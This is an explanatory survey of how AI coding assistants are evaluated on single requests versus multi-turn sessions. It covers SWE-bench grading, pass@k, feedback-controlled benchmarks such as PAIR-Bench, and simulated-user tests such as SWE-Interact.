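# Measuring AI coding assistants on tasks with repeated feedback, and why "90% complete" results are hard to compare

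## How coding assistants are tested, and what changes when they get feedback

An AI coding assistant, or coding agent, is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Developers describe what they want in ordinary language, look at the result, and then usually ask for something more. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of recorded sessions with real users, found that most sessions are iterative. Standard benchmarks instead give the assistant one complete request, let it work alone, and grade the final code with automatic checks. These tests give a fair idea of whether an assistant can solve a well-described problem, but they don't show how it handles a correction or whether a later addition breaks code that already worked.

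### What happens in one turn

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding assistant. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's message, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out any tool request, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message. Everything from the user's message to that reply is one turn.

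Each action inside the turn is a step. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding assistant, lists six likely steps for a request to fix failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The most important product of these steps is the workspace, meaning the files and installed software as the last step left them, and the least important is the closing reply.

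When a user sends another message, the harness sends the model the whole earlier conversation, including tool calls, with the new message at the end. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, gets one, and then complains that the bike shed is missing. The workspace also carries over. The prompt grows with the session, and when it nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost at that point. Short sessions mostly avoid this risk.

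### The one-request test

*SWE-bench* set the pattern for testing assistants on real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (code changes proposed to a project's maintainers) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that came with tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

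In each task, the assistant gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the repository as it stood before the human fix. It has to return a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. The repositories average 438,000 lines, while the human fix changes an average of about 33 lines in one or two files. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue reporting that a function in SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The matching test calls the function on that expression and compares the result with the right answer.

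Two sets of tests, both hidden from the assistant, determine the outcome. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) states the rule in notation where b is the repository before the fix, g is the human patch, ĝ is the assistant's patch, and b ⊕ g is the repository with g applied.

- The fail-to-pass set F holds tests that fail on b and pass on b ⊕ g. They check that the problem is gone.
- The pass-to-pass set P holds tests that pass on both. They check that the rest of the software still works.

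The assistant resolves the task when every test in F and P passes on b ⊕ ĝ. In SWE-bench, a median of 51 additional tests check existing behaviour, so the format measures damage to what the project could already do. It cannot measure damage to the assistant's own earlier work, because the assistant has not yet done any work on the project.

Evaluators using different harnesses may get different scores from the same model, because the details of a run matter. The research group Epoch AI describes its procedure on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. It runs each task in an isolated container without network access and deletes the project's later history, so that the model cannot look up the human solution. It also tells the model not to modify the tests, caps the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably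 on its machines.

### Resolve rate and pass@1

The resolve rate is the share of tasks whose final code passes every required check. A patch that passes 51 of 52 tests scores zero, the same as an empty file. In *Coding Evals*, a talk on how coding evaluations have grown from single lines to whole codebases, Jain (2025) points out that a final pass or fail gives only one bit of feedback about hours of work.

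Another common figure is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It comes from a family of measures that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used on 164 short programming problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it, the researchers generated n attempts at each problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

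pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random all fail. If three of ten attempts pass, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%, and pass@1 is 30%. If an evaluator runs each task once and requires every test to pass, pass@1 and the resolve rate are equal.

The five attempts in pass@5 are independent, so they don't represent a developer asking an assistant five times in a row. No attempt builds on earlier code or uses feedback, and someone who already has the tests must pick out the one that works. Chen and colleagues suggested that drawing many samples approximates the iteration and bug fixing of real programming, and for the models of 2021 that was perhaps the best approximation available.

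### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Many SWE-bench tasks were faulty. In 2024 OpenAI paid 93 developers to screen 1,699 of them, and 500 were selected for a new set, SWE-bench Verified. Companies then quoted their scores on this set when they released models. OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, engineers re-examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, such as tests that import a function by a name the issue never mentions. Second, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce human fixes or task descriptions from memory, which means some of the tasks were in their training data.

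The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen for being hard, so it is not the fault rate of the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, enough to make comparisons unreliable when the best scores are near 80% and only a few points apart. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but later withdrew the recommendation when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

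Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that a patch is good enough to merge. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review patches that the automatic grader had accepted. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. "Resolved" therefore means only that a patch passed these particular tests. These limits don't discredit the format, and nearly every test with feedback is still graded this way.

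### Steps are not turns

Researchers use "multi-turn" to mean either a long chain of steps within a single fixed request or a series of user messages that change, extend or correct the request. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) formally separates the two, defining a task as multi-turn if it has at least two user turns and using "multi-step" for the tool calls within a turn. Feedback enters only with the second user message, however many steps came before it.

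Other sources use these words differently, so comparing turn counts across them can be badly misleading. In the documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building on Claude Code, a turn is one pass through the model-and-tools cycle. Its example request to fix the failing tests in one file counts as four turns, although the user sent only one message. Under the definition above, the same request is one turn with five steps. In *ClawMark* (2026), a benchmark for office-style assistants, a turn is a simulated working day.

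An assistant can take many steps in answer to one message, so the number of steps is a poor guide to the number of turns. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) ran 75 tasks in two forms. In the one-request form, the assistant got the full specification in a single message, and Claude Opus 4.8 took an average of 56 steps per task and GPT 5.5 took 109. In the session form, a language model playing the developer opened with a vague request and introduced the requirements gradually. Both forms used the same final checks. Opus 4.8 fell from 50.7% of tasks resolved in the one-request form to 26.7% in the session form, and GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. The test itself probably caused some of that drop, because about 12% of the labels the researchers assigned to failures mark a requirement that the simulated user never passed on. Sonnet 4.6 started from a lower score and lost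 only 2.5 percentage points.

In UserSWE, scores rise as the messages accumulate. GPT-6-Astra resolved 12.5% of 72 tasks within one turn and 81.9% within eight, while Claude Fable 5.1 led after one turn with 31.9% and reached 76.4%. This is compatible with the result from Raghavendra and colleagues because the two studies use different baselines. Raghavendra and colleagues compare results from a session with results when the assistant has a complete specification from the start, whereas Wu and colleagues compare them with results after the session's incomplete first message. Feedback helps an assistant that began with too little information, but may still leave it worse off than one that had everything at the start. The change of leader is weaker evidence than the rise in scores, because only five of the 55 possible pairs among the eleven assistants differed with statistical confidence on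 first-turn success, and only five did on success over the full session.

### A short session, measured

An invented session shows what can be measured. A shop's software has 20 existing tests, and a developer asks an assistant for a command that exports a month's orders to a spreadsheet. Four hidden tests cover the export. The first version works except that the dates are a day early. The developer points this out, and the assistant fixes them. The developer then asks for refunds to appear in the same file, and two more tests cover them. The assistant restructures the export to include refunds. They are correct, but the command now crashes on a month without orders, which earlier versions handled. The developer runs into the crash and reports it, and the assistant fixes it.

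| State after | Export tests passed | Refund tests passed | Older tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1: first version | 3 of 4 | not yet required | 20 of 20 |
| Turn 2: correction | 4 of 4 | not yet required | 20 of 20 |
| Turn 3: new requirement | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 20 of 20 |
| Turn 4: repair | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 20 of 20 |

After the first turn, an evaluator can report correctness as the share of tests passed, which is 96% (23 of 24), or as whether the task is resolved, which it is not. After the second turn, the evaluator can also count corrections, and the original request needed one. It makes sense to count corrections separately from messages, because refunds were a new requirement and not a mistake by the assistant. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) similarly distinguishes requirements that arrive later from stated requirements that need correcting.

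After the third turn, only the export tests from the first turn reveal the crash. The tests of the newest request all pass, and so do the 20 tests that came with the project, which are the only ones that the pass-to-pass set of a one-request test would contain. Evaluators call such a loss a regression, and they catch it with cumulative tests, which check the newest requirement and every earlier one still in force. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave assistants chains of successive requests on the same code and found that regressions were the most frequent kind of first failure for every model tested, making up 37% to 55% of first failures. Protected tests broke in 1,251 places, and in 1,111 of them the broken tests were hidden tests of an earlier request in the same chain. The assistants could no longer consult the earlier conversation, so these figures may overstate the danger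 in one continuous session.

By the fourth turn everything passes, so a resolve rate measured on the final code counts the session as a success, just as it would if nothing had gone wrong. However, *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* reports that 20.9% of successful individual repairs still left other stated requirements unfinished.

Time and cost add up over all four turns. They include the assistant's working time, the tokens it reads and writes, and the minutes the developer spends finding the crash, which the assistant's logs do not record. In Raghavendra and colleagues' comparison, the average cost of a task rose from $2.78 to $9.84 for GPT 5.5 and from $5.09 to $11.80 for Opus 4.8 when the same work was done as a session.

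All these numbers also depend on what the developer typed. The developer complained about the dates only because this assistant got them wrong. Another assistant might have got the dates right but left out a column. The developer would then have sent a different message, and the two sessions would no longer contain the same task.

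## Tests that fix or control the feedback

To give several assistants the same session, an evaluator has to keep the feedback from varying with each assistant's code. One solution is to set a rule for what feedback an assistant gets after each attempt. The rule may specify only the kind of feedback or, at its strictest, the exact wording before the session starts.

### Nine feedback settings

Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *CONVCODEWORLD*, tested 21 models on 1,140 Python problems and varied the feedback. The model writes a first solution. If the solution fails, the model gets feedback and tries again, for up to ten turns. The feedback comes from three sources:

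- Compiler messages report errors in syntax and types. Every setting includes them.
- Test output reports which tests failed and how. A setting provides none, the output of some tests, or the output of the full set.
- Written advice comes from GPT-4o, which plays either a novice or an expert. The novice mostly puts the other feedback into words and may guess wrong about the cause. The expert compares the model's code with a correct solution and explains what to change. Some settings leave advice out.

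Three options for test output and three for advice make nine settings. For seven of the models, the table gives the percentage of problems solved within ten turns (called recall) and the results without feedback.

| Model | No feedback | Full test output | Full test output, novice advice | Expert advice only | Full test output, expert advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.8 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
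| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.0 | 63.8 | 68.1 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 89.7 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4 | 64.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 35.2 | 37.5 | 48.2 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 32.0 | 45.3 | 54.3 | 75.9 | 57.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 21.8 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 61.7 | 55.2 |

The ranking of the models depends on the feedback setting. GPT-4o was the best without feedback, but with expert advice alone it fell behind the two older OpenAI models, Llama 3.1 70B and, by half a point, the much smaller DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. GPT-4o still ranked first in every setting on mean reciprocal rank, which rewards solving a problem in fewer turns, because it solved more problems early, though it benefited less from later feedback.

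Weaker models with feedback also outscored stronger ones without it. CodeLlama 7B, the weakest in the table, solved 61.7% with expert advice, while GPT-4o solved 50.8% alone. The comparison is not quite fair, because CodeLlama had up to ten more attempts and an adviser with access to the answer. The gains also depended heavily on the kind of help. Full test output alone raised DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's score by only 2.3 points, while expert advice raised it by 47.6.

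In two of the nine settings, compiler messages alone and compiler messages with novice advice, no model in the main comparison gained more than 0.4 points. Python code with a logic error usually still compiles, and without test output the novice has nothing to restate. More feedback could also lower scores. Qwen1.5 32B dropped from 75.9% to 57.1% when it got test output in addition to expert advice, and Han and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle with complex feedback.

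The gain from training on one kind of feedback did not carry over to the others. ReflectionCoder 6.7B is DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B trained further on full test output plus novice advice. With that feedback, it scored 50.4%, compared with 48.2% for the original model, but with expert advice alone it scored 79.1%, compared with 82.8%.

Generating new advice for every attempt costs money and is hard to reproduce, so the researchers also recorded CodeLlama 7B's sessions and reused them in a version called ConvCodeBench. Every model receives CodeLlama's code with the feedback on it and writes the next revision. The rankings correlate with those from live sessions at 0.82 to 0.99, where 1 means an identical order, but the order at the top can still differ. With expert advice alone, GPT-4 led GPT-4o by 7.4 points in live sessions and trailed it by 0.3 in the recorded version. One possible reason is that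 the models in the recorded version were repairing CodeLlama's mistakes instead of their own.

### Why an uncontrolled hint measures the hint

The live version fixes the kind of advice, but GPT-4o still chooses which fault to discuss and how much to reveal. *When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet similar freedom. Claude first reduced each programming problem to a one-sentence summary for the model under test. It then used the full problem and a solution to provide feedback for up to five rounds. The form of the feedback, such as a single sentence or a paragraph, stayed the same within a session, but Claude could choose what to criticise.

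On 70 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, the ten models passed an average of 65.5% of tests when the feedback was written in paragraphs and 18.3% when it was a rewritten question. Some models moved four places in the ranking between the ordinary test and a session with feedback. The simulated user was wrong about whether the code worked in 4% to 23% of cases, depending on the problem set and the form of feedback.

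Suppose a model tries to repair the same buggy program twice. In the first run, the hint identifies the condition that the code forgot to check, and the model fixes it at once. In the second, the hint is that some outputs look too large, and the model spends its turns guessing. The scores differ even though the model and program are the same. An evaluator who compares two models using hints that vary this much can't tell whether one was better at repair or got more useful hints.

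### PAIR-Bench

Le, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback*, try to remove this luck by controlling which failure a hint addresses and how much it reveals. Their benchmark, PAIR-Bench, contains 440 faulty Python programs that people submitted to the contest site Codeforces. Each has 15 to 80 lines and passes between 10% and 55% of more than 100 tests. A session runs as follows:

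1. The model gets the problem and the faulty program and attempts a repair without a hint.
2. The harness runs the hidden tests and sorts the failures into scenarios. Two failing tests belong to the same scenario if they make a reference solution execute the same lines, expect output of the same shape, and fail in the same way, for instance by timing out. If this produces too many scenarios or very small ones, the harness drops the first criterion and, if necessary, the second.
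3. The harness picks the unresolved scenario with the most failing tests and draws a few of those tests as evidence.
4. A separate model, GPT-OSS 120B, writes a hint about this scenario at the current level, which starts at 1. A check rejects any hint that reveals something reserved for a higher level.
5. The model revises its program and the harness reruns every test. If the whole scenario now passes, the next scenario starts one level lower, though never below 1. If not, the next hint goes one level deeper. After three turns on a scenario, or a failed hint at level 6, the harness sets it aside.

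A session ends when every test passes, when no scenario is left, or after ten turns. A scenario reopens if a later revision breaks it. Grouping by symptoms gives every model the same procedure, but it doesn't guarantee that each scenario has a single cause, and Le and colleagues don't claim that it does.

The right-hand column of the next table applies the six levels to the error in the invented shop session, where the export showed orders a day early.

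| Level | What the hint reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Symptom | The wrong behaviour | Some dates in the file are wrong. |
| 2. Input pattern | The inputs that trigger it | It affects orders placed just after midnight. |
| 3. State tracking | The information that the code loses | The code ignores each order's time zone. |
| 4. Fault location | The suspicious part of the code | Look at the function that fills the date column. |
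| 5. Conceptual correction | The missing rule | The date must be the shop's local date. |
| 6. Repair direction | What to implement, without code | Convert each time to the shop's zone before removing the hours. |

With three turns per scenario, hints in the first scenario never go beyond level 3. A model receives the most explicit hints only after it has failed repeatedly.

The metrics are calculated for each revision. Let T be the set of all hidden tests and G the set of tests in the scenario that the hint addresses. F and P are the sets of tests that failed and passed before the revision, and F′ and P′ are the sets that failed and passed after it. |X| is the number of tests in a set X.

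- Targeted repair = |G ∩ P′| / |G|, the share of the hinted failures that the model fixed.
- Broader repair = |(F \ G) ∩ P′| / |T|, the other failures it fixed, as a share of all tests.
- Behaviour preservation = 1 − |P ∩ F′| / |T|, which falls when the revision breaks tests that used to pass.

Suppose a program passes 60 of 100 tests, and 25 of its 40 failures are in the hinted scenario. The revision fixes 20 of those 25 and 5 of the other 15 but breaks 3 tests that used to pass, so the program now passes 82. Targeted repair is 80%, broader repair is 5% and preservation is 97%. It is easy to overlook that targeted repair is a percentage of the 25 hinted failures, while the other two are percentages of all 100 tests. Le and colleagues find broader repair far below targeted repair for every model and conclude that most improvements stay local. But in this example, broader repair is only 5%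 even though the model fixed a third of the failures outside the hinted scenario.

Progress monotonicity is the share of turns in which the overall pass rate did not fall. Hint efficiency gives 6 points for a scenario the model closes at level 1, one point less for each deeper level, and 0 if the model never closes it. Gap closure divides the best improvement in the pass rate by the improvement that was still possible after the first attempt, so it gives credit for incomplete repairs.

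| Model | Fixed without hints (%) | Fixed within ten turns (%) | Turns without a fall in pass rate (%) | Hint efficiency (0–6) | Average turns to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.7 | 99.3 | 90.7 | 4.79 | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 53.2 | 95.5 | 81.4 | 3.76 | 3.27 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 35.9 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 3.61 | 3.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.8 | 85.5 | 76.4 | 3.80 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.7 | 85.9 | 71.6 | 3.21 | 4.39 |
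| Ministral 3 14B | 23.0 | 85.9 | 73.2 | 3.29 | 4.33 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 13.4 | 79.8 | 76.4 | 3.02 | 4.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.2 | 72.0 | 81.2 | 2.76 | 4.31 |

GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Ministral finished within half a point of each other, but GPT-4o-mini needed weaker hints and fewer turns, which the final percentage alone doesn't show.

Some of the improvement comes from trying again rather than from the hints. When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the same number of turns without hints, it fixed 78.6% of the programs, so about 25 points of its 42-point gain came from trying again and 17 from the hints. For Qwen3 Coder, about 22 points came from trying again and 33 from the hints.

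Le and colleagues also ran each model three times with these controlled hints and three times with hints that GPT-OSS 120B wrote freely. Control reduced the average standard deviation of the final score from 1.46 to 0.24 points. With free hints, Llama's standard deviation was 4.28 points, enough to reverse several places in the table. Three runs are few for estimating variation, but control reduced it for every model and shared metric. Free hints also usually gave higher scores, raising Gemma from 72.2% to 80.2%, perhaps because they revealed more. Control improved the consistency of the rankings less, raising agreement between runs from 0.905 to 0.982 on a scale where 1 means an identical order. An evaluator who only wants to rank models may therefore not need this much control.

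Even when a test controls its hints, scores depend on which model writes them. PAIR-Bench retested Gemini, Llama and Mistral with DeepSeek V3.2 writing the hints instead of GPT-OSS 120B. The three models kept their order, but Llama dropped from 85.9% to 75.0% and Mistral from 79.8% to 67.5%. With 15 turns in all and four per scenario, Mistral reached 90.2%. A final PAIR-Bench score therefore means little unless readers know which model wrote the hints and how many turns were allowed.

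*RECODE-H* extends graded feedback from contest puzzles to research software. Its 102 tasks come from research papers and their code repositories, and its feedback has five levels. Models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 improved substantially with richer feedback, though complex research code remained difficult.

### Scripts of successive requirements

Much of what developers type is a new request rather than a hint about a bug. *SR-Eval* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) scripts all of these requests in advance. The benchmark has 443 Python and Java tasks with 1,857 turns in total. In 314 tasks the model writes self-contained code, and in 129 it completes a function inside an existing repository. Language models split each complete specification into a core requirement and a few additions, then ordered them so that no message depends on a later one. Each turn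 has its own tests, which a reference solution for that turn must pass and the previous turn's solution must fail, so a model can't pass a turn by leaving its code unchanged.

The researchers tested 11 models. On the self-contained Python tasks, the best average accuracy per turn was 53.2%, but no model passed every turn in more than 20.4% of tasks. In Java, the figures were 56.5% and 22.7%. Inside repositories, no model completed more than 6.7% of the Python tasks or 20.0% of the Java tasks.

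To measure how much the models' earlier mistakes hurt their later turns, the researchers replaced the models' code with the reference solution before each new turn. In the self-contained Python tasks, the best accuracy per turn rose to 66.9%, but the best share of completed tasks only rose to 27.5%. A low completion rate is unsurprising at that accuracy, because a model that passes each turn with a probability of 67%, independently of the others, completes four turns in a row only about 20% of the time. Inherited mistakes lower the scores, but models still fail most sessions when every turn starts from correct code.

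The Java repository results need care because they cover only 40 tasks. The average gives every turn position equal weight, so the few tasks with a fourth or fifth turn count heavily. The results also depend on what the harness includes in the prompt at each turn. Qwen3-Coder completed 6 of the 40 tasks when its prompt contained the whole conversation and 13 when it contained only the latest code and the new request. It completed none when the prompt contained all the requests so far but no code. The best figure of 20.0% comes from the whole-conversation format, so it underestimates what one of the tested models could do.

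SR-Eval never tells a model that it has made a mistake. The next requirement arrives whether the last turn passed or failed.

### Splitting one prompt into several

A quicker way to script a session is to split an existing single-request task into several messages and reuse its tests. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues did this for six kinds of task, two of them in programming, in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (preprint 2025, conference version 2026). They ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, for a total of over 200,000 conversations, and report that average performance fell from 90% to 65% when the instruction was split across messages.

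On the Python tasks, splitting the instructions across several messages lowered GPT-4.1's score from 96.6% to 72.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 97.4% to 68.1% and o3's from 86.4% to 53.0%. In a control condition that listed the same pieces in one message, GPT-4.1 scored 88.7%, Gemini 95.7% and o3 87.2%, so most of the fall did not come from the rewording. The scoring favoured the split version, because a model could answer after every message and the researchers counted its best answer.

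Scores dropped mainly because the models became less consistent. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's 90th-percentile score over the ten runs with its 10th-percentile score. The high score fell by about 16% on average, while the gap between the two scores more than doubled. Models tended to answer too early, assume missing details and build on their own wrong answers. The experiment only partly fixed the feedback. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next, so that it could answer a question from the model. Every run used the same pieces, but their order and exact wording could change.

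In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) of JetBrains, which makes programming tools, applied the idea to full coding agents and also fixed the order. They used a language model to split 700 tasks from SWE-bench Pro into three messages each. The model had to keep every requirement, add none, copy technical details word for word, and make each message something the agent could act on at that point. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash, three times per task in each form.

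Splitting roughly doubled the cost of the agents' work but had no stable effect on the resolve rate, which rose for some models and fell for others. Most of these changes were no larger than the variation between runs of the same model. This does not prove that splitting is harmless, because Slinko and colleagues ran no significance tests and the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro may hide a real difference. A task whose tests reject correct code fails whether or not it is split.

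This result differs greatly from the 2025 result, and no experiment has isolated the reason. The JetBrains agents use newer models, and they can read the repository, run code and revise their files before the next message. The messages they receive are also complete requests, while those in the earlier study were fragments that made little sense alone. This last difference probably matters a good deal, since two recent models with tools did much worse in Raghavendra and colleagues' sessions, which opened with a vague request. Current agents seem to have less trouble with receiving a task in parts than with starting without knowing what the user wants.

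### What fixed feedback gains and loses

With a fixed script, anyone can send exactly the same messages to a new model later. When two models receive identical messages on the same task, a difference in their results cannot come from what the user typed. The evaluator can also change one thing at a time, as the one-message controls did for rewording. However, the messages cannot change in response to the code the model writes.

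| Test | Same messages for every model | Each model continues its own code | Feedback addresses its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvCodeWorld, live | No | Yes | Yes |
| ConvCodeBench, recorded | Yes | No | No |
| PAIR-Bench | No | Yes | Yes |
| SR-Eval, standard form | Yes | Yes | No |
| SWE-TaskFlow (the JetBrains test) | Yes | Yes | No |

No row can have "yes" in both the first and last columns, because models that make different mistakes need different corrections. PAIR-Bench comes closest to a compromise by fixing the feedback procedure but letting the wording vary. Simulated users respond more freely, but Slinko and colleagues point out that the simulated sessions vary from run to run and depend on assumptions about how users behave.

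The fully scripted tests contain new requirements and hardly any corrections, because a scripted correction may describe a mistake the assistant didn't make. If the assistant got the dates right, for example, a scripted complaint about wrong dates would be false and might lead it to break working code. A new requirement, such as a request to include refunds, makes sense whatever the assistant has done so far.

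## Tests that use a simulated user

Human developers could give each assistant corrections that a fixed script can't, but repeating the sessions for every new model would take a lot of their time. Many evaluators therefore use a second language model as a simulated user, which looks at the assistant's latest work and writes the developer's next message.

### What a simulated user knows and when it speaks

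SWE-Interact (Raghavendra et al.) runs the assistant and its workspace in one container and the simulated user in another. The simulated user's prompt contains the complete task specification but not the hidden tests. The simulated user stays silent until the assistant contacts it through a tool. It then gets a snapshot of the changes and can search and read the workspace with commands such as grep and git, but it can't edit code or run tests.

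The prompt also describes a persona, a busy senior developer who opens with a short request, approves any reasonable plan, and becomes demanding only when there is code to review. The user asks for one change at a time and tells the assistant to decide any question the specification leaves open. Before approving the work, the user checks the specification for function names, settings and other externally visible details that haven't come up yet. The persona is based on the most common type of user in the SWE-chat recordings.

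In one session, the user asks for a layer that lets a single network connection carry several independent streams. The user accepts the plan with one correction. Over the next four messages, the user asks for things that were in the specification from the start: different configuration fields, six specific counters, a different method for opening a stream, and a method that is missing.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds its simulated users from recordings of real sessions. Each simulated user's prompt describes what the original user wanted and lists the conditions that led to each follow-up message. After every turn, the simulated user reads a summary of the assistant's work and chooses one of five actions: ask a question, redirect the work, add a requirement, ask the assistant to check something external, or stay silent, which is the default. If it stays silent, the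 assistant continues, and the simulated user can still send the unused follow-up later. It can't interrupt a turn under way.

UserSWE separates what the simulated user may reveal from how the user talks. For each task, Wu, Luo and colleagues prepare a fixed pool of facts, including a clear and a vague description of the problem and a right and a wrong guess about its cause. The tests run after every turn. If the assistant has asked a question, the user answers it. Otherwise, the user raises the most serious visible failure. A sequence of personas drawn in advance controls the wording, so the user may complain in one turn that the export looks off, and in the next describe the error precisely but blame the wrong part of the code.

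Some simulated users also have the reference solution. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) gives its simulated user both the specification and the solution. Yang, Xie and colleagues do the same in *Talk2Code* for six types of user, from a student outside computer science to a senior developer. A user who has the solution can answer questions more reliably, but may also give it away or push the assistant towards one implementation. UserSWE reduces this risk by keeping any name that appears only in the human fix out of its pools.

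### SWE-Interact

Raghavendra and colleagues took 25 tasks from each of three benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and the refactoring part of SWE Atlas. They hand-picked tasks that had complex instructions with several layers of requirements. Each model attempted every task once with the full specification and again in two separate sessions, each with a different model playing the user.

| Model | Resolved, one request (%) | Resolved, session (%) | Steps, one request | Steps, session | Cost, one request | Cost, session |
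|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56 | 181 | $5.09 | $11.80 |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0 | 24.7 | 109 | 425 | $2.78 | $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 | 72 | 217 | $2.55 | $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 14.7 | 86 | 144 | not reported | not reported |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 54 | 175 | $2.96 | $6.10 |

The drop for the two best models is too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the models in the session form is much less certain. Opus 4.8 passed 40 of its 150 sessions (95% confidence interval 20.2% to 34.3%), and GPT 5.5 passed 37 (18.5% to 32.1%). Sonnet 4.6's interval overlaps both.

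In one of the longest sessions, the simulated user sent 27 messages and ran 332 commands to inspect the code, while the assistant took over 1,000 steps.

To see whether the assistants had found out what the user wanted, the researchers had GPT 5.5 break each specification into small goals with weights that add up to 100. For example, one goal for a function that reads durations is that it rejects fractions of a second. Sonnet 4.6 then scored the assistant's first plan and each later version of the code against these goals. By the end, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had covered over 90% of the goals on average but passed only about a fifth to a quarter of their sessions.

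Both numbers can be right, because an assistant can address a goal but get it slightly wrong, and one failed check fails the task. Nearly all the solutions that passed covered at least 90% of the goals, but many others with that much coverage failed. The coverage score is also more lenient than the tests, because a language model assigns it by reading the code. Raghavendra and colleagues suspect that the scoring model scored plans especially leniently, which may partly explain why coverage dropped for almost every model between the plan and the first version of the code.

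GPT 5.5 also labelled the causes of failure in 287 failed sessions, some of which had several labels. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. In a technical bug, the assistant understood the requirement but wrote faulty code. A forgotten requirement was one that the user had stated in an earlier turn and the assistant never implemented. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14%, and regressions a small share. Another 12% or so were requirements that the simulated user never passed on. One task required a function to use a built-in list of allowed websites when the caller didn't supply one. The simulated user never mentioned this, so the assistant failed a test for a requirement it had no way of knowing.

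### SWE-Together and counting corrections

SWE-Together draws 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions in four public collections, fewer than 1% of the recordings. The researchers kept only sessions with several user messages, substantial code changes, a public repository they could restore, and an outcome they could check on their own machines. These filters make the tasks testable but exclude much of what developers do with assistants, especially open-ended work and work that depends on a live service.

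A judge model decides the score instead of ordinary tests. For each task, a language model first writes a list of weighted goals based on the recording. The judge then inspects each assistant's final code, running it where necessary, and decides which goals it meets. A run counts as solved if those goals carry at least 85% of the weight. This avoids rejecting a good solution just because it differs from the original, but it makes the result depend on the judge.

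The benchmark also measures how much the user had to steer:

User Correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

A correction, which says outright that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track, counts as 1. A nudge, which only expresses doubt, counts as 0.2. New requirements, neutral questions and approvals count as 0. In the shop session from the first section, the complaint about the dates and the report of the crash are corrections, and the request to include refunds is a new requirement, so the total is 2. If the developer had asked whether the assistant was sure about months without orders instead of reporting the crash, the total would be 1.2. The weight of 0.2 is a convention, and a different weight could change the order of models with similar totals.

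Seven models ran every task twice on the same harness.

| Model | Runs solved (pass@1, %) | User Correction per session |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58 | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55 | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52 | 1.54 |
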